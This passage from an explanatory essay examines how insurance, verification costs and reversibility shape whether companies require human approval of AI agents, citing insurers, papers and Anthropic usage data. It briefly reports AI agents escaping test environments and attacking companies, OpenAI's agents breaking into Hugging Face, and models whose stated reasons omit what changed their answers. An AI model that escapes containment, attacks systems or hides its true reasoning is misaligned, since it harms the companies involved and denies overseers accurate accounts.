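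Data entry did most to stop MYCIN, but it is largely no longer an obstacle for today's AI. A language model can read a patient's notes, and the "ambient scribe", one of the fastest-spreading AI tools in medicine, listens to the consultation and writes the notes. Many doctors say it cuts their paperwork, according to Straight Arrow News, although insurers and regulators worry that it records more diagnoses and so inflates bills.

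Auditability, by contrast, has declined. When a doctor typed WHY, MYCIN displayed the rule it was using. A language model writes a much more readable answer, but Anthropic's experiments with hidden hints showed that the model's stated reasons can leave out what changed its answer. Updating a language model's knowledge takes less hand-editing than updating MYCIN's rules did, but each new version may behave differently and need retesting.

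The buyer can also be different. MYCIN needed a doctor willing to spend half an hour with it, so a doctor who didn't see the point could prevent its use by ignoring it. In Utah the patient answers the questions and pays the $4, so doctors who object have to persuade the state to stop it.

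## Do insurers restrain autonomous AI or make it possible?

The maker of the eye-screening device and Doctronic both carry malpractice insurance for AI that acts without a doctor checking each result. The insurance limits what one mistake can cost the company. It also gives the insurer a reason to ask how the AI works, since the insurer will have to pay for mistakes. Insurers could therefore hold autonomy back or make it affordable.

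### How a policy can change a design

Suppose a wholesaler wants an AI agent to pay its suppliers without an employee approving each payment. An insurer can refuse to cover the agent's mistakes, or cover them for a higher premium. It can make cover conditional on a control, such as a cap on each payment, and reject a claim if the wholesaler has removed the cap. It can also test the agent before setting a price and again at renewal.

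A price can also make a risk acceptable. Say the wholesaler has $300,000 in reserves, and there is a 1% chance each year that the agent will lose $1 million by sending it to the wrong account. The average loss is only $10,000 a year, but one mistake would close the business. The owner might well pay a reviewer $60,000 a year to catch four out of five such mistakes, even though this prevents only $8,000 of losses a year on average.

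Now an insurer offers to cover the whole loss, which could have ended the business. It charges $1.50 for every $1 it expects to pay out, so the annual premium is $15,000 without a reviewer and $3,000 with one. A reviewer would save $12,000 in premiums but cost $60,000 in wages, so the wholesaler buys the policy and drops the approval gate.

The result changes if the mistake is more likely, or if the insurer ignores the gate when it sets the price.

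| Chance of the mistake each year | Does the insurer charge less if there is a gate? | Premium without the gate | Premium with the gate | Is the $60,000 reviewer worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Yes | $15,000 | $3,000 | No |
| 10% | Yes | $150,000 | $30,000 | Yes |
| 10% | No | $150,000 | $150,000 | No |

In the last case, the wholesaler drops a reviewer who would have prevented $80,000 of losses a year. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else pays. Insurers usually counter it with a deductible, the part of each loss that the customer bears. But keeping the reviewer would save the wholesaler money only if the deductible exceeded $750,000, which is more than the wholesaler has. So whether insurance preserves an approval gate depends mostly on whether the insurer notices the gate and charges less for it.

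### Exclusions on file and exclusions in use

Most insurers don't yet price approval gates. The insurance broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk falls under silent cover, meaning that the policy neither names AI losses nor excludes them (*AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times). Insurers collected no premium for those losses but may have to pay for them.

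An insurer's quickest remedy is an exclusion, a clause that removes a kind of loss from a policy. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard wording for American insurers and is part of the data company Verisk, made new AI exclusions available for commercial general liability policies. These policies cover a business against claims by outsiders for injury, damaged property and harms such as defamation. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) gives Verisk's description of the exclusions.

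| Form | What it removes if the loss arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (such as defamation) |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under the separate cover for products and finished work |

If the kettle shop's chatbot told a customer that a cracked kettle was safe and the customer was scalded, CG 40 47 would probably remove cover for the injury and CG 40 48 would leave it in place. None of the forms affects a shop that overpays a refund, because general liability insurance never covered that kind of loss.

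Insurers have been quick to file generative AI exclusions, but the number of filings doesn't show how many policies contain them. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that Trades Coverage, which sells insurance to contractors, searched state records up to the end of July 2026 and found 4,078 such filings, of which 2,369 were in force. By April, Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had all filed to use the ISO forms or their own versions, according to *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026). That headline goes further than the evidence, because each record shows only that an insurer may use an exclusion in a particular state. One insurer filing one form across the country could create dozens of records without adding the clause to a single policy.

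Nobody seems to know how many policies contain the clauses. Joe Lam, who helped write the forms at Verisk, told Insurance Journal he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. AIG told the Illinois regulator that it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*, and a spokesman later said AIG adopts ISO's standard forms automatically. State regulators have not been much of an obstacle, approving more than 80% of the requests from Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, which cites The Information.

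W. R. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion is broader than the ISO forms. It applies to policies that protect directors, professionals and the managers of benefit plans. It excludes any claim arising out of the "use, deployment, or development" of AI "by any person or entity", according to the wording quoted in National Law Review. Read literally, that includes claims over a supplier's AI that the policyholder doesn't know about. But courts usually resolve ambiguous wording against the insurer, and no leading case has yet tested an AI exclusion.

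Verisk is considering further optional exclusions, including one for agentic AI. In October 2026 Nick Studer, who heads the insurance brokerage of Marsh, the world's largest broker, wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step". He said Marsh would advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer imposed such exclusions. Marsh's chief executive, John Doyle, asked for a more nuanced approach (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Marsh represents the companies that buy insurance, so its objection was to be expected, but it also has enough customers that insurers could lose business by imposing an unpopular exclusion. Studer accepted in the letter that agents and autonomous decisions create new exposures that insurers, brokers and clients will have to manage together.

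### What the exclusions do to a company's design

None of these exclusions gives a company a reason to prefer a bounded system. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* gives the ISO definition of generative AI, which covers any machine-learning system, trained on data, that can create content or responses. That includes both a model that drafts text for an employee to correct and an agent that acts alone. In Rosanes's example, a contractor uses AI for only one estimate on a job, but the insurer may refuse the whole claim if that estimate contributes to a later accident.

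The exclusions are meant only to protect insurers, but they could still favour control indirectly. A company without cover bears the whole loss, as the break-even formula assumes, and may also fear bankruptcy. The uninsured wholesaler paid for a reviewer that the insured one dropped. So a broad exclusion may do more than a badly priced policy to preserve approval gates.

Older policies create a more direct incentive because they assume that people make the mistakes. National Law Review gives the hypothetical example of an AI scribe that invents a note about a patient, who dies after a wrong diagnosis. If the physician read the note and missed the error, this is ordinary malpractice and the professional policy should pay. If the note went unread into a prescription order, coverage is much less clear. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), from the British law firm Stewarts, describes a similar problem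 for companies whose agents harm others, as OpenAI's did when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Errors-and-omissions insurance generally requires a wrongful act by the company itself, so showing that an agent went rogue may not be enough to trigger it.

A company that relies on such policies has a reason to keep a person in the process, because its insurer agreed to cover human mistakes. Insurers did not intend this incentive, and it will disappear as they write policies that address AI agents.

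### Policies that cover agents

Affirmative cover expressly includes AI losses. Munich Re, a German insurer and reinsurer, covers errors by AI models up to $50 million. Testudo, a British AI insurer, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) work with the Lloyd's of London market. Armilla AI and AXA XL also cover specific AI risks, such as models that perform worse than promised.

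According to Fortune (2025), AIUC publishes a standard called AIUC-1, arranges independent audits in which testers try to make an agent leak data, invent facts or act dangerously, and insures both the sellers and the users of agents. The founders compare this to crash tests for cars. Such testing is becoming normal for AI insurance policies. Before setting terms, insurers often run simulations to estimate a system's error rate, which the Wall Street Journal calls a de facto audit.

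Of these products, a policy that Cowbell plans to sell to small and medium-sized American businesses from 1 January 2027 comes closest to approval gates. National Law Review reports that it covers losses when an AI exceeds its authority, acts without required approval, exposes data or produces unsafe output. It can also pay for misdirected transactions and for the usage charges that build up when an agent keeps calling a paid model in a loop.

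Cover for an agent that acts "without required approval" pays when an approval gate fails, which isn't the same as requiring a gate. It may even make a company more relaxed about relying on one. But the wording could still reward limits. If the wholesaler's rules bar the agent from paying more than $10,000 without approval, a payment of $1 million is plainly outside its authority. If the rules let the agent pay whatever it judges right, the wholesaler would have to argue that the agent had exceeded an authority with no stated limit. A cautious buyer would write the limits down before signing.

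No insurer seems to have announced a policy that requires a person to approve an agent's actions, or premiums that rise with autonomy. *Client Alert*, an article on National Law Review, describes insurers adding special conditions and questions about AI at renewal, some of which may well concern human review. Explicit schemes are still only proposals. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) suggests that insurers measure systems' agency and charge more for high-agency systems in sensitive work, unless the owner adds safeguards. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends setting premiums by a system's specifications, safeguards, industry and performance in tests. Its lead author works for AIUC, and others work for QBE, Aon, OpenAI and Anthropic, so the paper is partly a plan for a market in which they hope to do business.

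Insurers that base premiums on test results will not necessarily favour human approval. An agent that makes few errors alone may cost the insurer less in claims than a worse agent with a tired reviewer. A company could therefore improve its agent's test results until a reviewer's wages exceeded what the reviewer saved in premiums.

### Why insurers find AI hard to price

Car insurers can estimate next year's accidents from millions of past ones, but AI insurers have very little history, and it goes out of date quickly. The length of task that agents can complete has been doubling about every four months, so a one-year policy can span three doublings. An agent that could only draft purchase orders when the wholesaler bought the policy may be placing them by the time it ends.

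Trout and colleagues estimate that reported AI incidents doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while usage grew by about 350% a year, which would mean that incidents per unit of usage fell by roughly 80% in two years. They warn that the public data are too noisy to support strong conclusions. They also think the largest possible losses are growing, from an invented refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. Total losses could therefore rise even if incidents became less frequent, and an insurer would have trouble detecting that from a few years of data.

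The bigger obstacle is that many customers may suffer the same failure at once. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $100,000. If the failures are independent, it pays about ten claims, or $1 million, in an average year. It has more than 20 claims in fewer than one year in 500, so it can hold $2 million to be safe. If investors want 8% a year on that money, claims and capital together cost about $1,160 per customer.

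Now suppose all 1,000 customers use the same model, and a faulty update makes every agent fail at the same time, once a century on average. The average loss is still $1 million a year. But the insurer must be able to pay $100 million at once, which raises the cost per customer to about $9,000. Few customers would pay that to cover an average loss of $1,000.

AI risk lies somewhere between those cases. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models for more than 80% of deployments. Kevin Kalinich of Aon has said that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not thousands of simultaneous claims caused by one widely used model. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends that insurers exclude losses caused by a failure at the model's developer. That would make ordinary errors insurable but leave the deployer with the loss it could least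 afford. Insurers would need detailed logs to show which failures came from the developer, so the exclusion would give them a reason to require an audit trail.

The policy wording also has to define what counts as one loss. The faulty update cost the kettle shop £198,000 in 50 mistaken refunds. If the shop's policy has a £5,000 deductible and the insurer treats the update as one event, the shop recovers £193,000. If the insurer treats each refund as a separate event, every loss is £3,960, which is below the deductible, so the shop recovers nothing. Stewarts points out that thousands of agent actions could count as one event or many.

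Buyers know more about their own systems than insurers do, so an insurer that charges everyone the same will attract careless companies and lose careful ones, who can see that they are paying too much. As the careful ones leave, the average claim rises and the insurer has to keep raising its price. Testing each system is the usual remedy for this adverse selection, but the results no longer apply once the model is replaced. A test that takes a specialist a week may also be far too expensive for a shop, even if it makes sense for a bank.

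Cyber insurers faced several of these problems in 2026, after AI agents escaped from test environments and attacked real companies. *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), a Reuters report published in Claims Journal, describes their response based on accounts from eight executives and several analysts. MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing their policy wording in August. Insurers were mostly clarifying how existing policies apply when AI is involved, rather than excluding it. QBE said that an AI event that leads to a conventional cyber incident would remain covered.

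Some insurers were discussing narrower exclusions, though. One would remove coverage for losses that a single AI model causes at many companies at once. The other concerns an agent that makes an expensive decision while working as designed, with access its owner gave it. Cyber policies usually require a security event, such as a break-in. The wholesaler's $1 million payment could easily go uncovered, because an agent that uses its own valid credentials to pay the wrong supplier hasn't broken in.

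A 2026 report by RAND, an American research institute, describes an "emerging mismatch" between rapid adoption of AI and a fragmented insurance market. The Wall Street Journal also cites the report's warning that AI losses don't fit existing categories, so insurers and customers will dispute what is covered. A company can therefore have six policies and still not know which, if any, would pay for its AI agent's mistake.

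### Can insurers act as regulators?

Legal scholars disagree about whether insurance makes dangerous activities safer. Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that insurers can do much of a regulator's work. Insurers estimate how often harm happens and which safety measures are worth their cost, and they lose money if their estimates are wrong. They can also inspect and advise customers, charge safer ones less and refuse claims from those who break the policy's terms.

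Insurers helped found Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical equipment, because faulty wiring was causing fires they had to pay for. In the 1980s American malpractice insurers opened their files to anaesthetists, who studied past accidents and wrote safer procedures. Trout and colleagues report that doctors who followed the procedures got premium reductions of 15% to 25%, and that anaesthesia deaths fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s. Better monitoring equipment arrived in the same years, so insurers can't take credit for all of the improvement.

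Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that such cases are less typical than they look. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) presents evidence for their view. Insurers underprice risks to win customers, fail to cooperate with one another, and sometimes encourage customers to comply only superficially or hide information. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) adds a reason why insurers invest too little in safety. If one insurer pays for research or writes a good safety code, its competitors can use it for free.

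The point about hidden information also applies to auditability. In October 2026 David Sacks, an investor who sits on the White House's AI task force, suggested that insurers could deny cover to executives when staff had reported a safety problem internally. That would frighten executives into fixing problems, but it could also persuade them that they are safer if staff don't report problems.

Trout, who also works at AIUC, tries to settle the dispute by asking what would happen without insurance. If a company already takes the right amount of care, insurance can only make it more careless. Insurance can help when a company takes too little care, for example because it couldn't pay for the damage or because its managers are overconfident. On this reasoning, insurance helps most with rare disasters that hurt outsiders and least with small losses and faulty products, since customers who notice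 those go elsewhere. A misbehaving refund agent causes small losses of this kind, so insurers probably won't do much to restrain ordinary business agents unless they also worry about a mass failure.

### What happened with cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is the closest test of these arguments, because it also covers software that changes quickly and can fail at many companies at once. It also began with silent cover. After the NotPetya malware spread around the world in June 2017, the drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under property policies that didn't mention cyber attacks. The insurers refused to pay, arguing that Russia had launched the malware and that the policies excluded acts of war. New Jersey courts sided with Merck, and the last insurers settled in early 2024. From 2020, Lloyd's required its members to state in each policy whether it covered cyber losses.

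Specialist cyber policies were cheap at first, and insurers asked little of buyers. Then criminals turned to ransomware, which locks a company's files until it pays. The rating agency Fitch calculated that American cyber insurers spent 73% of their premiums on claims and related legal costs in 2020, up from an average of 42% over the previous five years. Marsh reported that American cyber insurance prices rose 130% in the year to the end of 2021. Insurers also began to insist on security controls, above all multi-factor authentication, which requires a code or device as well as a password.

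This supports Ben-Shahar and Logue to some extent, since many companies adopted a useful control because they couldn't otherwise get insurance. Abraham and Schwarcz could point out that insurers began requiring it only after years of heavy losses, and that competition pushed prices down again from 2023. In the wholesaler example, a price war would move insurers from the second row of the table towards the third if they competed by asking fewer questions.

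The checks were often weak. In 2022 Travelers asked a federal court to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an Illinois electronics company that had suffered a ransomware attack. The company had said in its application that it used multi-factor authentication, but according to Travelers it used it only to protect its firewall. The company agreed to give up the policy. A business could lose its cover in the same way if it told its insurer that a person approves every payment, while one employee accepted 300 an hour. A token reviewer may help a company defend itself against a negligence claim, but its insurer has a financial reason to prove that the review was a sham.

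Cyber insurers also made it harder to learn from attacks. Schwarcz, with Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods, found that they sent hacked customers to lawyers, who controlled the technical investigation to keep it confidential in court. Some investigators stopped writing reports altogether. If AI insurers did the same, a company could have an audit trail but avoid using it after the accidents that mattered most.

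The old checklist is little help with AI, either. Erin Kenneally, who runs a company that supplies evidence to underwriters, examined 357 publicly reported AI incidents from about April 2025 to March 2026. She told Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, that no standard cyber control would have prevented or much reduced the harm in 329 of them. A password check can show who is logged in, but not whether a payment made by an authorised agent was correct or within the limits its owner set. Payment caps and approval gates are meant to prevent such errors, so insurers who learn from these incidents have a reason to ask about them.

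Cyber insurers asked for controls that were cheap, easy to describe on a form and compatible with doing more business online. They never tried to keep companies off the internet, and their customers went on to connect more of their systems to it.

### When insurance ends up licensing autonomy

If AI insurance develops in the same way, insurers will favour controls that limit the largest loss. A reviewer who catches four out of five mistakes still leaves the insurer exposed to a $1 million claim. Software that stops the agent from paying out more than $10,000 a day across all recipients cuts the largest possible daily loss by 99%, costs almost nothing to run and is easy for an inspector to test. The wholesaler would then pay a smaller premium, and its agent would be more tightly bounded but would make payments without human approval.

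Insurance is most likely to let companies use agents without human review where many companies use them for the same modest task, their losses are mostly independent, and the insurer can retest the agent after each update for less than a reviewer would cost. Refunds meet the first condition and could meet the others. Large payments are harder to insure, because a policy limit of $50 million, though generous for a shop, is trivial for a bank that moves billions a day. The bank would still bear most of the loss from a serious mistake, so it would have its own reasons to keep requiring human approval.

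In surveys that Trout and colleagues cite, about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI for fear of errors, and more than 90% wanted insurance designed for generative AI. Two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums for it. If they meant it, affirmative cover will let companies go ahead with projects they are now holding back. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, treats this as one of the benefits. Companies adopt safeguards to lower their premiums, the safeguards become standard and cheaper, and more companies then use the technology. Insurers gain too, because they earn premiums only on agents that companies are willing to use.

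Insurers can restrain a company by refusing cover only if the company needs it. Trout and colleagues note that financiers won't lease aircraft to airlines without adequate insurance, so an aviation insurer can ground a plane by refusing cover. Few companies face a similar requirement for AI agents. According to Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026), the largest AI companies can't buy as much insurance as they want, and some have considered setting aside investors' money to pay claims themselves.

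Companies with little to lose have even less reason to buy insurance. The start-up in the earlier example could never pay for the £5 million loss it might cause, so it would not spend £1,000 a year on a safeguard, and it would hardly spend £5,000 or more on a policy covering the full amount. *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* proposes making insurance compulsory for certain uses of AI. If the law required the start-up to carry £5 million of cover, the safeguard would be cheaper than the premium, provided that its insurer charged less to companies that had the safeguard and checked that it was working.

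## Which tasks are handed over to autonomous AI first?

Insurance could soon let a shop stop reviewing refunds, but it is much less likely to let a bank stop reviewing large payments. A more general prediction, which doesn't depend on insurance, is that companies will first stop requiring approval for an AI's actions in tasks where undoing errors and checking the work are both cheap.

Quick checks favour autonomy when software can do them, or when a person can do them after the agent has acted and still reverse a mistake. They also make approval easy to keep, since an employee who can check a refund in two seconds spends almost no time approving it. The choice depends on whether a person or program will catch most errors before they become hard to undo.

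| | Cheap to check | Expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to undo | Fixing a bug in a separate copy of a well-tested program | Choosing a shop's online adverts |
| Expensive to undo | Paying a supplier's invoice by bank transfer | Choosing a drug for a seriously ill patient |

Software can compare an invoice with its order, but recovering money sent to the wrong account may take years, as Citibank found. A shop may never learn whether an advert increased sales, though it can withdraw the advert in minutes.

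On this prediction, bug fixes come first and drug choices last, with no firm order between adverts and invoices. It would be wrong if hospitals let agents choose drugs for seriously ill patients while software companies still had people approve every bug fix. It would also be wrong if companies generally let agents release software to customers without approval but required approval for editing a draft. Heavy use of AI isn't evidence either way, since a lawyer may draft every contract with AI and still read each one before sending it.

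The size of the loss matters too. A café that lets an AI choose its music can't take back a bad song and would struggle to measure whether customers enjoyed it, but nobody would pay an employee to approve each song. The prediction is only useful for tasks where an uncorrected error would be expensive.

### Why software fits so well

Suppose an agent changes the kettle shop's checkout program. It works on a branch, a separate copy of the code, so customers don't see its mistakes. A compiler, which translates code into a form the computer can run, catches many kinds of error within seconds. Tests then run the program on cases with known answers, such as two £40 kettles with a 10% discount, which should cost £72. Version history keeps earlier versions of the code, so an engineer can restore yesterday's program with one command.

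Finally, the shop can release the new program in stages. If a fault costs £1 per visitor and the shop has 10,000 visitors an hour, releasing the faulty program to everyone would cost £10,000 an hour. Releasing it to 1% of visitors first would cost £100 an hour, although a rare fault may take longer to show up among so few people.

Programmers developed these tools over decades to protect themselves from one another's mistakes, and the tools also guard against agents' mistakes with little extra effort. A law firm that wanted the same protection would have to invent most of the tools.

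Software tasks still vary widely. *The Coding Agent Autonomy Curve* (2026), an engineer's essay, estimates that the costs of a coding agent's actions differ by a factor of at least ten million, from reading a file to releasing a program to a whole fleet of machines. The essay therefore objects to giving an agent a single autonomy setting for all its work. *Agentic Autonomy Levels* (2026) similarly advises engineers to consider how much autonomy each task deserves and "what verification makes that level defensible". In the interviews by Pan and colleagues, the only agent that explored freely worked on code that tests could check.

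### The economics of checking

*Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024), a short blog post, gives an extreme example of a problem whose answers are easy to check. If someone multiplies two 1,000-digit primes, it is practically impossible to recover them from the product, but a computer can check a proposed answer in a split second. An unreliable AI is acceptable for a problem like that because wrong answers are so easy to reject.

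In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei proposed a "verifier's law", which holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Training is easiest when people agree on what a good solution is and a computer can check many solutions quickly, with results that closely track their quality. It also helps if solutions can be ranked. Many tasks don't meet these conditions. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes as long to check as to do, and testing whether a new diet works takes years. But people can make some tasks easier to check by preparing an answer key or tests beforehand.

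Wei's law is about how good AI becomes at a task, not whether a company will let it work without approval. The two are hard to separate in practice, because good tests make an agent better at coding and also let its owner see when it has failed.

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) analyse delegation by modelling the cost of verifying a task as *w* × *t* / *S*, where *w* is the checker's wage, *t* is the time until the outcome is known and *S* is the checker's experience. A compiler error appears in milliseconds, while a bad venture capital investment may take years to show, and the person who approved it remains responsible all that time. More experienced checkers spot problems sooner but earn more. If doubling a checker's experience triples the wage, verification costs 50% more.

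Catalini and colleagues use the model to make a different prediction for tasks where an agent is cheap to run but its work is too expensive to verify. They expect competition to push companies into using the agent anyway, because the companies keep the gains while other people bear much of the risk. They compare this to the sale of thalidomide before anyone had established its long-term effects. Which prediction holds therefore depends on whether companies bear the cost of their own errors. The paper is purely theoretical, so it can't show how often they do.

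Individual employees face a similar choice. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models workers who choose how much to delegate to AI and how carefully to check it, and finds that their choices shift abruptly wherever checking takes a lot of effort. Suppose a report takes 20 minutes to write. An AI drafts it in one minute, but one draft in five is wrong and the employee has to rewrite it, which adds four minutes on average. If a check that catches every error takes 14 minutes, delegating takes 19 minutes in total and saves one. If the check takes 16 minutes, delegating takes 21, so writing the report is faster. Skipping the check reduces the time to one minute, which is tempting for anyone who won't have to answer for the errors.

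### What Anthropic's usage data show

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people use agents. It draws on a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as searching a database or sending a message) that customers' agents made through Anthropic's public API, and on whole sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

Claude classified the tool calls. Software engineering accounted for nearly half, and no other field for more than a few percent. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, such as emailing a customer. Claude also scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, and few groups of similar actions scored high on both.

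These results fit the prediction, but the 0.8% is weaker evidence than it looks, because most steps in any computer work change nothing. An employee who reads 200 messages and sends two replies takes an irreversible action about 1% of the time, even with no restrictions. The figure is also per call, so an agent that makes 100 calls per job would take about four irreversible actions in every five jobs. A better test would be whether people approve irreversible actions more often than reversible ones, but the headline figures don't show that.

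Sampling individual calls also exaggerates software's share of the jobs agents do. If a coding agent makes 200 calls per bug fix, a refund agent makes four per refund, and both do the same number of jobs, coding accounts for 98% of the calls but half of the jobs. The Decoder's headline, *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, is therefore misleading, because about half the calls came from outside software even though sampling calls favours software.

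Anthropic found that Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so the 73% figure for human involvement is an upper bound on what was visible in the calls. But customers might review the agent's work later, in systems that Anthropic can't see. Anthropic also couldn't tell real actions from tests, and several of the riskiest groups looked like security exercises. The data come from one developer between late 2025 and early 2026.

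In the Claude Code sessions, supervision changed as users gained experience. By default, the agent asks the user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. The median turn, measured from when Claude starts working to when it stops, lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then fell somewhat.

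Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch for problems. They may also interrupt more because they attempt harder work. Some of the increase in automatic approval may come from people turning off a default they never liked. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which users who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention, so giving up approvals may lose less protection than it seems to. None of this means the code became easier to undo. The prediction concerns which tasks people stop approving first, while their growing trust in the tool seems to affect when they stop.

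In the sample of tool calls, people were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. This is compatible with the prediction, because a complex task can still be easy to check. Writing a compiler, one of Anthropic's examples of a complex task, takes a lot of effort, but there is an obvious way to test the result, which is to see whether it correctly translates programs whose behaviour is already known.

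Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. Claude took about five actions per request from a novice and about twelve per request from an expert. The difference fits the idea that expertise makes checking easier, though experts may simply give clearer instructions.

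Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. The share spent operating software rose from 14% to 21%, and the share spent on writing and data analysis roughly doubled to about 20%. These growing uses are often harder to undo or check than a bug fix, which suggests that people are extending their use of the tool beyond the easiest cases. The follow-up didn't measure irreversible actions again, and it left out sessions that ran without a user present, where autonomy is presumably highest.

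Software also leads in independent data. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute examined 177,436 tools that developers had published using the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. Software and IT tools made up 67% of these, and the servers (the small programs that supply such tools) devoted to them had 90% of downloads. Tools that can change something rose from 27% to 65% of downloads between November 2024 and February 2026. Downloads don't show what a tool did after it was installed, and developers are probably overrepresented. On another platform that recorded actual use, the share of IT tools was nearer 80%.

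### Cases that don't fit neatly

Customer service is hard to reconcile with the prediction. Companies have handed over a great deal of it, and Anthropic found agents sorting customers' requests with high autonomy. The errors are fairly easy to undo, since a company can often make up for a wrong answer with an apology or a refund. But the answers are hard to check, and Klarna's customers and managers disagreed about the quality of its chatbot. Companies probably hand over the work because each mistake does them little harm, partly because many customers never complain. That is closer to what Catalini and colleagues predict than to an explanation based on careful checking.

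Computers were buying and selling shares without human approval long before language models, but most trading programs follow fixed rules and limits, so they are bounded systems rather than autonomous agents. Trading software also tracks a firm's profits and losses continuously. The firm can reverse a mistaken purchase by selling, and if it notices within a second, the price has rarely moved far. Errors become dangerous when they are large or go on too long. In 2012, a faulty software update at the American firm Knight Capital sent out a flood of unintended orders and cost the firm more than $400 million in about 45 minutes.

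Cryptocurrency is a harder case because completed transfers normally can't be cancelled. In Anthropic's sample, a group of tool calls in which agents traded cryptocurrency for profit had an average autonomy score of 7.7 out of 10, though Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades really happened. Stein found that high-stakes financial work had far more agent tools than the general pattern would predict. The number of public servers that could make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, but this increase of about 34 times was similar to the increase of about 36 times in public agent tools of all kinds. People who experiment with their own money can also take risks that a company's finance department would not allow.

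In marketing, a shop can count clicks on an advert within hours, but clicks may not show whether the advert increased sales. To find that out, the shop would have to show the advert to a random half of its audience and compare purchases. Damage to its reputation might take months to notice. A shop that trusts its click counts may therefore hand over its advertising to autonomous AI earlier than it should. It can delete an offensive advert in minutes, but it can't delete the screenshots people have taken.

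Even code can pass every test and fail much later, because tests cover only what their author thought of. If the agent writes the tests as well, they may contain the same misunderstanding as the code. Catalini and colleagues warn of this problem whenever one AI checks another, since the two may share blind spots.

Failures that surface late are also harder to undo. Suppose an agent introduces a rounding error that adds a penny to 400,000 invoices, and the company finds it eight months later. Restoring the old code takes a minute, but correcting the invoices takes much longer, and other programmers may have built on the faulty code in the meantime. So a company that classes all tested code as reversible will hand over too much. It would do better to estimate how long each kind of error usually stays hidden and compare that with how long the error stays easy to fix.

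### Other reasons why software might lead

Software's lead has other explanations besides the prediction. Programmers have published enormous amounts of code for AI to learn from. They are expensive to employ, so automating their work saves a lot of money. They also built the agents and were the first to try them.

High wages are the weakest of these explanations, since lawyers and doctors are also well paid and have handed over much less. The other two are harder to rule out. Anthropic says that software engineers were the first to build and use agents at scale, and that it is unclear whether other fields will follow the same path. It also says that checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take a lot of effort, which could slow the growth of trust in agents.

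Studies of whole occupations have trouble separating the explanations for which tasks are handed over first. *What Work is AI Actually Doing?* (2025) examined which task characteristics predict AI use, but people can use AI for a task without letting it work autonomously. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) scored 19,265 work task descriptions by how much they consist of execution. It found only weak evidence that jobs heavy in execution shrank faster in sectors that had adopted more AI, and it could not separate a sector's use of AI from its use of software in general.

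Comparing tasks within one occupation is more informative, because the workers, wages and habits are much the same. Caylent's survey allows a rough comparison of this kind. The leaders surveyed were much more cautious about incidents than about other work in live systems, and neither wages nor early adoption can explain that difference. The comparison is not conclusive, because agents may also be worse at handling incidents than at routine work. Stein found something similar in medicine, where agent tools help process images but don't authorise prescriptions.

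How accountants and lawyers come to use agents will also help show why software leads. If it leads only because programmers started earlier, accountants and lawyers should give agents similar freedom after a few years of use. If the main reason is that other work is harder to check, they will still review and approve the work that can't be tested, even as experienced users.

### Making mistakes easier to undo

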